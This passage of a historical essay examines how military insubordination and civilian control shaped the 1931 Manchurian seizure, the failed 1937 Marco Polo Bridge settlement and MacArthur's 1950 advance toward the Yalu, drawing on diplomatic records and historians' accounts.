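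The day after the attack, Prime Minister Wakatsuki asked a court secretary, "How can his majesty's military act without his sanction?" Wakatsuki's orders to the army had to go through the war minister, Minami. Wakatsuki later testified that Minami showed him a map every day with a line the army would not cross, and that the army crossed it almost every day. Lieutenant Colonel Hashimoto Kingoro, one of the officers Minami sent to Mukden to explain the cabinet's policy, later admitted he had been in the plot.

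Easy victories also made the cabinet's warnings look foolish. The army took Kirin on 21 September without firing a shot, after its agents stirred up unrest there so that it could claim to be protecting Japanese residents. In November it entered Tsitsihar, in the north, and the Soviet Union did nothing. Japan lost 2,530 men in the whole conquest, a small number for so large a territory.

At home, the depression had led many people to see Manchuria as Japan's economic "lifeline". The conspirators had encouraged this idea with pamphlets and speaking tours before the attack, and the newspapers took it up eagerly afterwards. The opposition Seiyukai party attacked the cabinet as weak. In the election of February 1932, after Wakatsuki had left office, his party lost 127 seats and its majority.

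Ministers also had reason to fear for their lives. A gunman had shot Wakatsuki's predecessor, Hamaguchi Osachi, in November 1930 for signing a naval disarmament treaty, and Hamaguchi died the following August. In October 1931 Hashimoto and other members of the Cherry Blossom Society, a secret group of army officers, planned a coup in which they would kill Wakatsuki and Shidehara. An officer told the police, and Minami had the leaders arrested. Rumours of further coups persisted for months, and Anderson thinks they led Shidehara and others to resist the army less.

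By mid-October rumors also circulated in Tokyo that the Kwantung Army might secede from Japan and keep Manchuria for itself. Ishiwara apparently sent a telegram threatening this if the government kept interfering. The threat may have been a bluff, but army headquarters took it seriously enough to investigate. In November Colonel Dohihara Kenji went to Tientsin to fetch Puyi, the deposed emperor of China, whom the army wanted as a figurehead. When the Japanese consul general there tried to stop him on Shidehara's instructions, Dohihara warned that the Kwantung Army might break with the government.

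### Adoption and rewards

Wakatsuki hoped that a coalition with the Seiyukai might be strong enough to restrain the army. According to the National Diet Library's *Manchurian Incident of 1931*, the attempt only caused more political turmoil, and his cabinet fell on 12 December.

His successor, Inukai Tsuyoshi, led a party that wanted to keep Manchuria, but he had friends among China's revolutionaries and worried about the army's indiscipline. Huang's *Sino-Japanese Peace Negotiations over the Mukden Incident* recounts that Inukai sent a secret envoy to China on his third day in office. He hoped to settle with the Chinese first and then present the Kwantung Army with an agreement that would leave it no excuse to go on fighting. By 24 December the envoy had reached a preliminary understanding with Sun Fo, the head of China's new administration. A Chinese commission would take over the government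 of Manchuria and push Zhang Xueliang aside, and the two countries would then discuss a Japanese withdrawal. The talks later broke down.

Meanwhile, radical officers had secured the War Ministry for one of their favourites, General Araki Sadao. On 23 December the Kwantung Army began to advance on Chinchow, the last seat of Zhang's government in Manchuria. Four days later a conference in the emperor's presence approved the operation, making the conquest official policy after the army had again acted before receiving approval.

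On 1 March 1932 the army's Chinese clients proclaimed the state of Manchukuo, which was nominally independent but controlled in practice by the Kwantung Army. Prime Minister Inukai delayed recognizing it out of concern for foreign opinion. In May young army and navy officers murdered him in his residence, and Japan recognized Manchukuo that September.

In a letter of February 1932, Inukai complained that middle-ranking officers had banded together in Manchuria and left their superiors no choice but to approve their actions. He feared that this would become a habit. The Japanese term for juniors forcing their seniors to act is gekokujō. According to a State Department memorandum of January 1933, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, Debuchi Katsuji, had told the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, that a group of officers no more senior than lieutenant colonel controlled the Japanese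 government.

The rewards made further insubordination more likely. Itagaki rose to full general and served as war minister. Ishiwara received a decoration for the invasion and became a colonel ahead of most of his classmates. After 1928, officers could expect to escape punishment for unauthorized violence in Manchuria, and after 1932 they could also hope for promotion.

### How much of the army was involved

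In Anderson's account, a few middle-ranking officers defied both the cabinet and their military superiors. The Tokyo tribunal found a wider conspiracy that included officers of the General Staff, with Tatekawa as its leader in Tokyo. It also concluded that Minami had deliberately shielded the Kwantung Army from the cabinet, and noted that he had admitted after the war that he favoured the army's action.

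The tribunal tried Minami and Itagaki on charges that included conspiracy, so it had a reason to look for a common plan. Minami's conduct does not fit such a plan very well. He passed on the cabinet's orders and broke up the October coup, and Anderson thinks he felt bound by the emperor's wishes. But Ishiwara and Itagaki clearly had help. Someone at headquarters leaked Tatekawa's mission, Tatekawa chose not to carry it out, and the Korea Army had agreed in advance to send troops.

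The army's leaders in Tokyo could evidently stop the Kwantung Army when they were willing to give a clear order and insist on it. On 23 November Shidehara assured the American ambassador that Japan would not attack Chinchow, but four days later Japanese troops set out towards the city. Stimson protested, and on 29 November the chief of the General Staff ordered Honjo to recall them, which he did. The generals in Tokyo were usually unwilling to intervene this firmly, probably because many of them approved of the result even if they would not have ordered the attack.

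The action was still unauthorized, because the cabinet had not approved it and the emperor had endorsed the cabinet's policy of restraint. But a foreign government that attributed it to two rebellious staff officers alone would have overestimated what Tokyo could achieve by dismissing them.

### How China and the Soviet Union responded

The Chinese government had to decide whether negotiating with Tokyo was worthwhile. On 19 September the finance minister, T. V. Soong, suggested to a Japanese diplomat that each side appoint three representatives to a joint commission. By the time Shidehara's acceptance arrived, the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had returned on 21 September from a campaign against the Communists, and his government had appealed to the League of Nations the same day. Soong withdrew the proposal because the Kwantung Army had widened its operations every day, and he doubted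 that the Japanese government could control it. He refused to negotiate until the army returned to its original positions.

Hu Hanmin, a rival of Chiang's with supporters in Canton, also believed that a small group of ambitious officers was responsible. Unlike Soong, he wanted direct talks at once, to exploit the rift between the cabinet and the army before the crisis grew. Eugene Chen, the foreign minister of a rival government in Canton, agreed that the Japanese government had played no part, but he also blamed Zhang Xueliang for provoking the Kwantung Army. This view suited Chen, whose government wanted to be rid of both Chiang and Zhang.

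Hu was right about the rift, but Soong had the better argument about what to do. The cabinet could sign an agreement to withdraw, but it could not make the army comply.

Zhang's policy of non-resistance avoided a battle that might have given the Japanese a better excuse, and it left little doubt that Japan was the aggressor. It also made the conquest easier. The American chargé in Tokyo reported in *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* (Neville, 1931) that many Japanese took their easy victories as proof that the Chinese army was too undisciplined to keep order.

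The Soviet Union asked Tokyo about the safety of its railway and did little else. The Soviet foreign commissar said he had no interest in the affair and compared it to the fighting of 1929, when Japan had stayed neutral. In December Moscow offered Japan a non-aggression pact, which Japan did not accept. In February Japanese troops occupied Harbin, in the region where the cabinet had once been afraid to send troops.

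### Whether patience helped Tokyo's moderates

On 19 September Stimson told reporters that subordinates had apparently clashed at Mukden, and that the Kellogg Pact of 1928, in which states had renounced war, therefore did not apply. According to the State Department's *List of Papers*, a guide to the diplomatic correspondence, by 22 September the department considered the operation aggressive and carefully prepared. In the State Department's *Memorandum Handed by the Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Debuchi)* (1931), delivered that day, Stimson expressed confidence that the Japanese government had not intended the situation, but he held that government largely responsible for putting matters right because its forces controlled South Manchuria.

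Johnson (1931), the American minister in China, thought Stimson's assumption too generous. He argued in *The Minister in China (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had planned the occupation long in advance and carried it out too systematically for it to be the work of "minor and irresponsible officials". He was right about the planning, but the planners were staff officers, whose job was to prepare operations, so their care did not show that the cabinet had approved.

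Stimson chose to be patient. When the League considered sending a commission of inquiry to Manchuria, he objected that this would unite the Japanese behind their army. His under secretary, William Castle, told the British chargé that they should all support Shidehara "to the limit", and the chargé agreed. On 24 September Washington sent identical notes to Japan and China asking both to refrain from further hostilities. Shidehara asked that the note to Japan not be published.

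There was a good case for this policy. Shidehara did oppose the attack, and Neville reported that he had dreaded such an incident. Stimson was also right about Japanese opinion. Time reported that almost every newspaper in Japan denounced him on its front page after word spread that he had accused the Japanese army of running "amuck". He also had little to threaten Japan with. The State Department's *Mukden Incident* explains that few Americans thought their interests in Manchuria worth a military intervention, and that the depression left little support for economic sanctions.

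But Wakatsuki and Shidehara had argued at home that expansion would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps war, and their argument weakened with each week that none of these followed. Foreign patience was meant to strengthen Shidehara, but it helped to change his mind. Huang finds that he moved from firm opposition to tacit support as the army's successes mounted and foreign governments failed to react.

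Army leaders paid some attention to foreign opinion. On 15 November Minami told Honjo to keep Puyi out of politics for the time being, because installing him would spoil Japan's position at the League and might provoke American intervention. The recall from Chinchow followed two weeks later. In both cases the army only postponed its plans, but Shidehara could have made use of more such delays.

Stimson and the League also accepted assurances that required very little of the cabinet. Debuchi told Stimson privately that the attack did not represent his government, but the cabinet's statement of 24 September blamed Chinese troops for the explosion and defended the army's response. The next day Debuchi told Castle that Wakatsuki and Shidehara had largely regained control. On 30 September, with Japan's consent, the League Council passed a resolution under which Japanese troops would withdraw to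 the railway zone as soon as possible.

The Kwantung Army then bombed Chinchow, and the General Staff declared it would not withdraw to the railway zone. When Stimson asked for an explanation, Shidehara answered that the bombing was unimportant. Stimson recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* that he told Debuchi he was now "greatly disturbed". Shidehara later disavowed the bombing as an isolated military action.

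Stimson's patience was reasonable in September, when the Japanese cabinet had just ordered the army to halt and he could not yet know whether it would obey. By the second week of October he knew that it had not. He should have threatened consequences for the broken promise then, and Shidehara could have used the threat in cabinet. That might not have been enough, since Shidehara also had to worry about assassins.

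Washington became firmer. Stimson urged the League to use all the pressure within its authority, and an American sat in on its Council for the first time. In December the Council agreed to send a commission of inquiry under Lord Lytton, which Japan accepted on condition that its troops could continue to act against "bandits". On 7 January 1932, almost four weeks after Wakatsuki and Shidehara had left office, Stimson announced that the United States would not recognize changes made in violation of its treaty rights or the Kellogg Pact.

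## Marco Polo Bridge 1937: why the local settlement failed

On the night of 7 July 1937, someone fired at Japanese soldiers training near the Marco Polo Bridge, outside Beiping (now Beijing). Officers on the spot signed a settlement within four days, but on 28 July the Japanese army attacked all around the city, beginning a war that lasted eight years. Unlike the Mukden attack of 1931, this clash is not known to have been planned.

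### The night of 7–8 July

Japan had a treaty right to keep troops in the area because China had agreed in 1901, after the Boxer Rising, that foreign powers could guard the railway between Beiping and the sea. By 1937 Japan's China Garrison Army, headquartered in Tientsin, had somewhere between 7,000 and 15,000 men, far more than any other power's guard.

The Chinese troops there belonged to the 29th Army, a regional force that only loosely obeyed Chiang Kai-shek's government in Nanjing. Its commander, Song Zheyuan, also ran the two surrounding provinces, Hebei and Chahar. Among his generals, Zhang Zizhong of the 38th Division was willing to compromise with Japan, but Feng Zhi'an, whose 37th Division held the bridge and the walled town of Wanping beside it, was not.

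The Japanese company heard two shots at about 10:40 p.m. Its commander stopped the exercise, called the roll and found a private missing. The man had only lost his way, and by two in the morning the Chinese authorities knew he was safe. But Colonel Mutaguchi Renya, the regimental commander, had already ordered a battalion to prepare for battle, negotiate with the Chinese and search Wanping. Iwatani's *Revisiting the Outbreak of the Sino-Japanese War* (2024) describes how the search for the soldier turned into a hunt for whoever had fired.

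Around three o'clock Major Sakurai Tokutaro, a Japanese adviser to the 29th Army, visited Qin Dechun, Beiping's mayor and Song's deputy. They agreed to send no more units. Qin added that any armed men outside the walls were probably bandits, and that the Japanese could attack them. He presumably wanted to disown the shooting, but the Japanese later used his remark to justify firing outside the walls. After more shots, Mutaguchi allowed the battalion to return fire. At 5:30 the Chinese fired on the battalion to stop its advance, while a joint investigating party was still talking inside Wanping.

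The Tokyo war crimes tribunal, the IMTFE, considered the incident the next step in a Japanese plan to subjugate China. It had some grounds for suspicion. The Japanese had tried to acquire land near the bridge, which controlled Beiping's railway to the south. Their troops were holding exercises that night without the notice they had promised to give. In June the chief of staff of the Kwantung Army, Tojo Hideki, had urged Tokyo to strike the Nanjing government.

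This shows that some officers wanted a war, but nobody has found conspirators like those at Mukden. *A Reconsideration of the Marco Polo Bridge Incident* (1963) cites the tribunal's conclusion that the army's planning that spring was not aimed mainly at conquering China. According to Iwatani's *From Marco Polo Bridge to Shanghai*, the General Staff had no plan for a general war with China, and on the evening of 8 July it ordered the garrison to avoid further force.

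### How the officers on the spot reached agreement

Zhang Zizhong, negotiating in Tientsin, agreed that the Chinese troops would withdraw at five in the morning on 9 July. At that hour they opened fire instead, because the Japanese had cut the telephone lines and the order had not reached them. A Japanese adviser and several Chinese officers then took the order to Wanping, and the withdrawal began. The Peace Preservation Corps, a Chinese constabulary, was supposed to take over the town, but Feng, on Song's orders, sent some of his own soldiers in disguise. The Japanese mistook them for reinforcements and clashed with them.

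On 10 July the General Staff telegraphed its terms to the garrison and told it to avoid political questions. That evening Feng's troops captured Longwangmiao, a position near the bridge. Mutaguchi counter-attacked on his own initiative, and his brigade commander, Major General Kawabe, silently let him. Iwatani thinks Feng had made most of the Chinese decisions to fight up to this point, and that Song only approved the attack of the 10th afterwards. Both armies therefore had commanders ready to act without waiting for their superiors.

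The talks nearly broke down overnight because the Chinese were willing to punish those responsible but not to withdraw. Major Imai Takeo, Japan's assistant military attaché, offered to pull back the Japanese troops at the same time, and the Chinese accepted. On the evening of 11 July, Zhang Zizhong and his colleague Zhang Yunrong signed an agreement that the 29th Army would express regret, punish those responsible and prevent a recurrence. The army would also keep its soldiers out of Wanping and Longwangmiao, leaving security to the Peace Preservation Corps, and suppress anti-Japanese groups, including the Communists and the Blue Shirts, a Nationalist organization.

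The negotiators could agree because they were arguing only about where a few hundred men should stand. Using the constabulary to hold Wanping let Japan get the soldiers out while the town stayed in Chinese hands. Both commands wanted to avoid a wider fight, and several of the negotiators already knew one another. According to Press' *Serious Trouble Feared* (1937), Japanese liaison officers were fraternizing with the Chinese gendarmes in Wanping on the 11th.

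The officers who signed the local settlement could not bind their governments, and Zhang Zizhong did not command Feng's division. Song did not tell Chiang the terms until 22 July.

### Reinforcements from both sides

While Imai was negotiating, the cabinet of Prince Konoe Fumimaro decided to send troops to north China. Units from Manchuria and Korea would go first, and three divisions from Japan could follow. The confidential policy, translated in ibiblio's *China Policy of the Japanese Government*, was to use a show of force to obtain an apology, and to not send the new troops if they proved unnecessary.

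Konoe's public announcement left out the promise to abandon the dispatch. It called the incident a deliberate Chinese attack and, on the day the Chinese signed the local settlement, declared that they had "finally flatly refused to negotiate in Peiping". Two days later the army postponed sending the divisions from Japan, but the other reinforcements kept coming.

The announcement misled even the garrison's new commander, Lieutenant General Katsuki Kiyoshi. On the morning of the 11th the war minister had told him to look for a political solution. Bad weather then delayed him in Seoul, where he learned of the announcement and concluded that war was becoming unavoidable. When he reached Tientsin, his headquarters was more interested in the reinforcements than in the settlement.

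The cabinet had acted partly on reports that Chiang was sending four divisions of his Central Army north. Chiang had ordered troops to move, but the first were mostly regional forces, and few set out before the middle of July. As late as the 16th, the American military attaché, Joseph Stilwell, had no confirmation that Central Army troops were advancing. Chiang believed he could end the crisis peacefully only by showing that he would fight. The Japanese government thought much the same about its own show of force, and each side's reinforcements seemed to confirm the other's fears.

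On 17 July Chiang gave a speech at Lushan. Mao lists its four conditions for a settlement in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. China's sovereignty and territory had to remain intact, and nobody could unlawfully change the administration of Hebei and Chahar. Outsiders could not get officials appointed by Nanjing dismissed, or restrict where the 29th Army was stationed. According to State Department records, a Japanese diplomat in Nanjing told the American embassy that publication of the speech had helped to put the crisis beyond improvement.

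### The terms grow

Song visited Katsuki on 18 July, and the Japanese took his remarks as the apology they wanted. In the U.S. State Department's account, both men expressed regret for the dead, and Song promised only to consider punishing his officers. The next day, his representatives accepted further demands.

| Date | Troop movements required of the Chinese | Other demands |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, agreement | Keep soldiers out of Wanping and Longwangmiao | Regret, punishment, action against anti-Japanese groups |
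| 19 July, detailed agreement | Move the 37th Division out of Beiping | Specific measures against Communists, anti-Japanese officials and anti-Japanese teaching |
| 26 July, ultimatum | Move the 37th Division west of the Yongding River by noon on the 28th, then on to Baoding | None |

For a few days the settlement seemed to be working, despite an artillery exchange at the bridge on 20 July. Song dismissed the battalion commander responsible for the bridge and began moving the 37th Division south. On 21 July the garrison advised Tokyo that it did not need the divisions from Japan.

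Two days later General Xiong Bin, Chiang's deputy chief of staff, arrived in Beiping, and the withdrawal stopped. He brought word that Chiang accepted the terms of 11 July but wanted the ban on troops at Wanping to be temporary. Chiang also considered it extremely important that Japan withdraw the reinforcements it had sent since the 7th. Moving the whole 37th Division, however, would violate the conditions he had announced at Lushan. Iwatani infers that Song decided to stall. When Japanese officers questioned him on the 24th, Song said he knew of no promise to move the entire division. He may have been telling the truth, since his negotiators had not briefed him properly.

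### Langfang and Guang'anmen

On 25 July a Japanese company went to Langfang, on the railway between Beiping and Tientsin, to repair a military telephone line. Zhang Zizhong had reluctantly given permission, but according to the Japanese, his troops surrounded the company and attacked it at about 11 p.m. The Chinese said that Japanese reinforcements had demanded the station and then attacked first. Iwatani finds the Japanese version closer to the facts. The attack shocked the Japanese garrison's leaders because they had regarded Zhang's division as friendly, and they gave up on negotiation.

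The next evening a Japanese battalion reached Beiping's Guang'anmen gate in 26 trucks, on its way to protect Japanese residents. Inouye's *The North China Incident Through the Lens of the Bureaucratic Politics Model* reports that the Japanese had planned to give only half an hour's notice, so that the Chinese would have less chance to refuse. The battalion then arrived late. After an argument the Chinese opened the gate, but they began firing when only a few trucks had passed through. Three Japanese died. Early reports led the garrison to fear that it had lost the whole battalion, and it ordered a general attack.

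Iwatani thinks the shooting at Guang'anmen surprised Song's generals, since they were trying to gain time. It was still reckless to send small detachments through hostile troops at such a moment, even if Katsuki saw it as part of his ordinary duties.

### Ishiwara's change of position

In Tokyo, the most influential opponent of war was Ishiwara Kanji, who had helped plan the seizure of Manchuria and now headed the General Staff's operations division. He expected a war of endurance in China that would use up forces Japan needed against the Soviet Union. Most of his fellow officers wanted to attack China, but only in a limited campaign in the north.

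Ishiwara could not easily demand obedience, because the army had rewarded his own defiance in 1931. On 22 July his subordinate Colonel Muto, who wanted to mobilize, told him that one of them ought to resign.

He was also inconsistent. On 11 July he agreed to the reinforcements as a precaution, because troops from Japan would need weeks to arrive, then worked to hold them back. After Langfang he telegraphed Katsuki, "Chastise them completely," and promised that the General Staff would take responsibility. At one in the morning on the 27th, he telephoned the War Ministry to demand the divisions from Japan at once. He still did not want a long war, and on 29 July he was hoping for a settlement with Nanjing. But he could not leave an outnumbered garrison without help, so his policy of restraint lasted only until the next serious clash.

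Tokyo's authorization was much clearer than in 1931. The General Staff cancelled its order against expansion before the offensive, and the cabinet approved the mobilization on 27 July. Unauthorized attacks by men such as Feng and Mutaguchi helped wreck the truce, but the Japanese government chose to respond with a large campaign.

### Could China treat the incident as local?

After Japan seized Manchuria, Chinese leaders had good reason to doubt that a "local incident" would stay local. On 8 July, Chiang Kai-shek wrote in his diary that the Japanese might be trying to bring north China under their control. Later, at Lushan, he placed the clash in a sequence that began with the loss of the north-eastern provinces (ibiblio, *Gist of statement made by Chiang Kai-shek*).

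In September 1936 Japanese and Chinese troops had clashed at Fengtai, a railway junction near Beiping. They settled the matter immediately, but according to the IMTFE the Japanese then used the clash as a pretext to reinforce and occupy the town. To the Chinese, a settlement at Wanping could easily look like a repetition. Inouye quotes the Chinese foreign minister as saying that his government was convinced Japan had accepted the truce only to prepare for a larger operation.

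This suspicion did not stop Chinese leaders from accepting a local settlement. Until about the middle of July, Song thought the Japanese were only making threats and would not escalate. Chiang approved the 11 July terms once he knew them. As late as 25 July, the State Department had reliable indications that his government would let even the 19 July terms pass as a local matter. The memory of 1931 mainly affected what Chiang needed to see before he trusted Japan. Withdrawing the reinforcements would have been a credible signal that Japan wanted nothing more. Instead, Tokyo postponed some divisions and kept the others in place while increasing its demands.

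Iwatani doubts the truce could have lasted long in any case. The 29th Army's soldiers were so anti-Japanese that some wept at news of the settlement. The division due to replace Feng's in Beiping was at least as hostile. More clashes were probably coming, but without the reinforcements the two sides might have contained them, as they had the first.

### Chiang's resolve and the battle for Shanghai

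Another explanation puts more weight on Chiang's decision to fight. He ordered troops north on 9 July, before Konoe's announcement. On 19 July he wrote in his diary, "We have no choice but to fight." Iwatani argues that Japanese officers had missed a change in Chinese policy since 1936. They still expected toughness to produce concessions, while China's defence preparations had given its leaders more confidence.

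At the end of July Chiang began preparing for battle at Shanghai, about 1,000 kilometres to the south, where his best troops were better placed to fight. His government formally decided on war on 7 August. On 11 August he ordered his forces to surround the city, and after skirmishes broke out on the 13th he ordered an attack. Japan's hardliners had been thinking of a limited war in the north. The large-scale fighting that Chiang chose to start at Shanghai did more than the clash at the bridge to turn the conflict into a national war.

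Chiang's decisions about Shanghai do not explain why the local settlement failed, because he made them after the Japanese ultimatum. On 23 July he was still willing to accept the terms signed at Beiping. On 31 July he wrote that he regretted letting public opinion sway him and not buying more time to prepare.

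## Korea 1950: MacArthur's advance to the Yalu and China's reading of it

Unlike Japan's prime ministers in the 1930s, President Harry Truman had undisputed legal command of his country's armed forces. He still struggled to control General Douglas MacArthur, who led the United Nations forces in the Korean War. On 24 October 1950 MacArthur sent American troops towards the Chinese border, contrary to the policy his superiors had given him four weeks earlier. A month later a large Chinese army drove them back. But the Chinese had begun crossing into Korea on 19 October, five days before MacArthur's order.

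The war started on 25 June, when North Korea invaded the South. Its army soon confined the defenders to a corner around the port of Pusan. MacArthur landed troops far behind the invaders at Inchon on 15 September, and by the end of the month the North Korean army was in flight. Washington had to decide how far to chase it. The 38th parallel divided the two Koreas, and the border with Manchuria, much of it along the Yalu River, was well to the north.

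### The September directive

On 27 September, with Truman's approval, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent MacArthur a directive to destroy North Korea's armed forces and allowed him to cross the 38th parallel to do it. He could operate there only if no major Soviet or Chinese force had entered North Korea and neither country had announced that it would enter or threatened to oppose him. *Crossing the Parallel*, a chapter of the US Army's official history on Korean War Online, gives the directive's text.

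The Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that "under no circumstances" could his troops cross into Manchuria or the Soviet Union, and that he could not bomb either. They added that "as a matter of policy" only Korean ground troops would operate in the provinces next to the Soviet Union or in the area along the Manchurian border.

The invasion of North Korea was American policy, so MacArthur did not exceed his authority by carrying it out. The UN General Assembly indirectly endorsed the invasion on 7 October, when it called for steps to ensure stability throughout Korea.

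At the end of September George Marshall, the secretary of defense, had also written to MacArthur about going north of the 38th parallel: "We want you to feel unhampered tactically and strategically." Marshall was reacting to a report that some units would halt at the parallel to regroup. He worried that announcing the halt might force a vote at the UN, where members preferred to find that MacArthur had crossed out of military necessity. His message did not mention the troops near the Chinese border.

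### The order of 24 October

MacArthur relaxed the rule that only Korean troops should operate near the border in two steps. On 17 October he let his other forces advance to a line that came within 40 miles of Manchuria, and reserved the area beyond it for South Koreans. The Joint Chiefs had never defined the border area, so their directive could at least be read to allow this. A week later he made the line only an initial objective and told his commanders to drive north as fast as they could with all their forces.

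The Joint Chiefs learned of the second order after MacArthur had issued it. They replied that he undoubtedly had sound reasons, and that they would like to know them because the matter caused "some concern". Korean War Online's *Signs of Victory*, a later chapter of the official history, summarizes his answer of 25 October. MacArthur said that the South Koreans had too few men and too few good officers to hold the border. He argued that the Joint Chiefs' directive stated a policy rather than a ban, and that they had said it could change. He added that Marshall's message had loosened the restrictions in any case, and that he had covered the whole subject with Truman on Wake Island on 15 October.

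The wording of the directive supports MacArthur a little, because the Joint Chiefs used much stronger language about crossing the border than about which troops should approach it. But the policy was theirs to change, and he had not asked them to change it. Marshall's message was about the 38th parallel. None of the others at the Wake Island conference recorded any discussion of sending non-Korean troops to the border. However, Truman and MacArthur first talked alone, according to the president's statement published by the Truman Library (1950), so the notes do not settle whether the two men discussed it.

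The order was insubordinate because MacArthur knew the policy and contradicted it without permission. It was unauthorized only briefly, because the Joint Chiefs read his explanation and let the order stand. MacArthur was also open about what he was doing. On 30 October he told Truman that he expected to be "fairly well established in the border area" in a week or so (MacArthur, 1950, *Message from Douglas MacArthur to Harry Truman*).

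### Defiance and indecision

General J. Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, told a Senate inquiry in 1951 that the order of 24 October was an example of MacArthur violating his instructions. The official history calls the order extraordinary and also describes it as conflicting with the directive. General Matthew Ridgway, then on the army staff in Washington, later recalled that in early December he asked the air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, why the Joint Chiefs did not tell MacArthur what to do, and that Vandenberg answered that MacArthur would not obey.

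Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Truman's White House, put more of the blame on Washington. By mid-November Chinese troops had attacked once and withdrawn, and MacArthur's forces were widely scattered. The secretaries of state and defense and the Joint Chiefs were uneasy about this, yet none of them asked Truman to change MacArthur's orders. They were reluctant because several of them had doubted that the Inchon landing would work, and MacArthur had proved them wrong.

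Collins was right about the order, and Neustadt was right about the month that followed. Washington had also been careless with its own conditions for advancing into North Korea. Before Inchon, officials thought it "possible, but not probable" that China and the Soviet Union would both stay passive as UN forces neared the parallel, according to a paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1950, Korea, Volume VII* (1950). They envisaged a ground advance into the North only if both did stay passive. The September directive also made a Chinese threat to intervene a reason not to continue. When China made that threat in early October, the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to keep fighting, even against major Chinese units, as long as he had a reasonable chance of success.

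The dispute over the Yalu bridges suggests that Vandenberg was too pessimistic about whether orders to MacArthur would work. In early November MacArthur told his air commander, George Stratemeyer, to destroy the Korean ends of the bridges to Manchuria. Stratemeyer informed Washington, where officials feared that bombs would fall on China and knew that the United States had promised to consult Britain first. Shortly before the bombers were due to leave, the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to postpone all bombing within five miles of the border.

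MacArthur protested furiously to the Joint Chiefs that men and supplies were pouring across the Yalu bridges, and asked them to take the matter to Truman, but he held the bombers back. Truman then allowed him to attack the Korean ends of the bridges, provided that the aircraft stayed out of Manchuria and spared the dams and power plants on the river. The raids cut only some of the bridges, and the Yalu soon froze hard enough to carry traffic. MacArthur complained about these restrictions for years, but he had obeyed a precise prohibition that arrived in time, and the Joint Chiefs never sent him one like it about the October advance.

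### Beijing's timetable

China's leaders had been preparing for a possible war since the summer. On 27 June Truman had sent the Seventh Fleet to the strait between China and Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek's government had fled after losing the civil war. Mao Zedong's government had been planning to invade the island, and its premier, Zhou Enlai, called the fleet's arrival armed aggression against China. In July Beijing began assembling an army in Manchuria. By 31 August MacArthur's intelligence chief estimated that China had about 246,000 regular troops there.

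| Date in October 1950 | UN side | Chinese and Soviet side |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | South Korean troops cross the parallel | Stalin asks for Chinese troops; Zhou warns Washington |
| 7–9 | UN resolution; American troops cross in force | Mao tells Stalin that China will send troops |
| 12–13 | Advance on Pyongyang continues | Mao pauses; the leadership confirms the decision |
| 15–17 | Wake Island; MacArthur moves the limit for non-Korean troops | Final preparations |
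| 19 | Pyongyang falls | Chinese troops start crossing the Yalu |
| 24–25 | MacArthur removes the limit | First clash, with South Korean troops |

Soon after midnight on 3 October, Zhou summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, to deliver his warning. *China's Road to the Korean War* (Chen, 1994) recounts that Zhou said China would not stay out if American troops crossed the parallel, but would treat a crossing by South Korean troops alone differently. The message reached Washington within hours, but Truman distrusted Panikkar and suspected that Beijing was trying to influence the coming UN vote.

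The Chinese leaders had not agreed to carry out the threat. Stalin had asked them, in a *Ciphered Telegram* (1950) of 1 October, to consider moving five or six divisions, described as volunteers, to the parallel to give the North Koreans cover while they regrouped. Mao's reply exists in two versions. In the text Beijing published, he says China has decided to send troops. In the Russian text, available from the Wilson Center (1950), he thinks it better to be patient and hold them back, but says the decision is not final.

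The scholar Alexander Mansurov considered the Chinese version unreliable or unsent, according to The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War*. His explanation is more likely because Mao also told a North Korean envoy on 3 October that China could not send troops. Zhou's threat was therefore partly a bluff when he made it, but it soon stopped being one.

Stalin pressed Mao to take the risk, and the Chinese leadership met on 4 and 5 October to debate it. On 8 October Mao sent Stalin a message through Roshchin (1950), the Soviet ambassador, saying that the troops might start crossing around the 15th. Zhou flew to see Stalin the same day. When Stalin would not promise immediate air cover, Mao halted preparations for a day or so.

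On the evening of 13 October, Mao summoned the Soviet ambassador and said that his senior colleagues thought China should help the Koreans (Roshchin's *Ciphered Telegram No. 25612*). Mao told Zhou Enlai that the Politburo had agreed to go ahead even without Soviet air support (*Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*, 1950). If China held back, he said, the enemy would advance to the Yalu, tie down the army in Manchuria and threaten the region's electricity supply.

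Historians know of no minutes from the decisive meetings, only attendance lists, so they cannot be sure which argument persuaded the doubters. It is clearer that on 13 October MacArthur had not yet issued either of his two orders.

### Whether MacArthur's disobedience mattered

MacArthur's defiance did not cause China's intervention. Mao had already inferred, from an advance that Truman authorized, that the Americans would come to the Yalu. Older accounts, such as Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), treat that advance as the main reason for the Chinese decision. Chen argues that Mao also wanted to restore China's standing in the world and sustain its revolution at home, and that he was leaning towards war well before Inchon. On Chen's reading, even a halt at the 38th parallel might not have kept China out of the war.

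Mao's hesitation in early October fits Whiting's view somewhat better. If Mao had settled on war in August, it is odd that he turned down both Stalin and the North Koreans when they finally asked him to intervene. The fleet off Taiwan still mattered, because it had convinced Chinese leaders that the United States was hostile before any American soldier entered North Korea, which made it hard for Washington to reassure them about the border.

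The speed of the advance more plausibly affected how the war developed. On 14 October Mao told Zhou that the Chinese would first form a defensive line in the northern mountains. If the UN forces stopped at Pyongyang and Wonsan, across the narrow part of the peninsula, he would not attack them for six months. He meant to use the time to train and equip his army for an offensive, but it would also have given diplomats a chance to negotiate.

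The UN forces did not stop, and on 21 October Mao decided to attack the South Korean divisions advancing towards his forces. The Joint Chiefs' policy had always allowed those divisions to go to the border. The Chinese first fought the South Korean 1st Division on 25 October, so this battle could have happened even if MacArthur had followed the directive exactly.

MacArthur's insubordinate order mainly endangered his own troops. To carry it out quickly, General Edward Almond landed the American 7th Division at Iwon, 105 miles north-east of Wonsan, and other American units pushed deep into the mountains. Many of these units were far apart and hard to supply when the Chinese attacked in strength in late November.

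### Why Beijing had little reason to tell general from president

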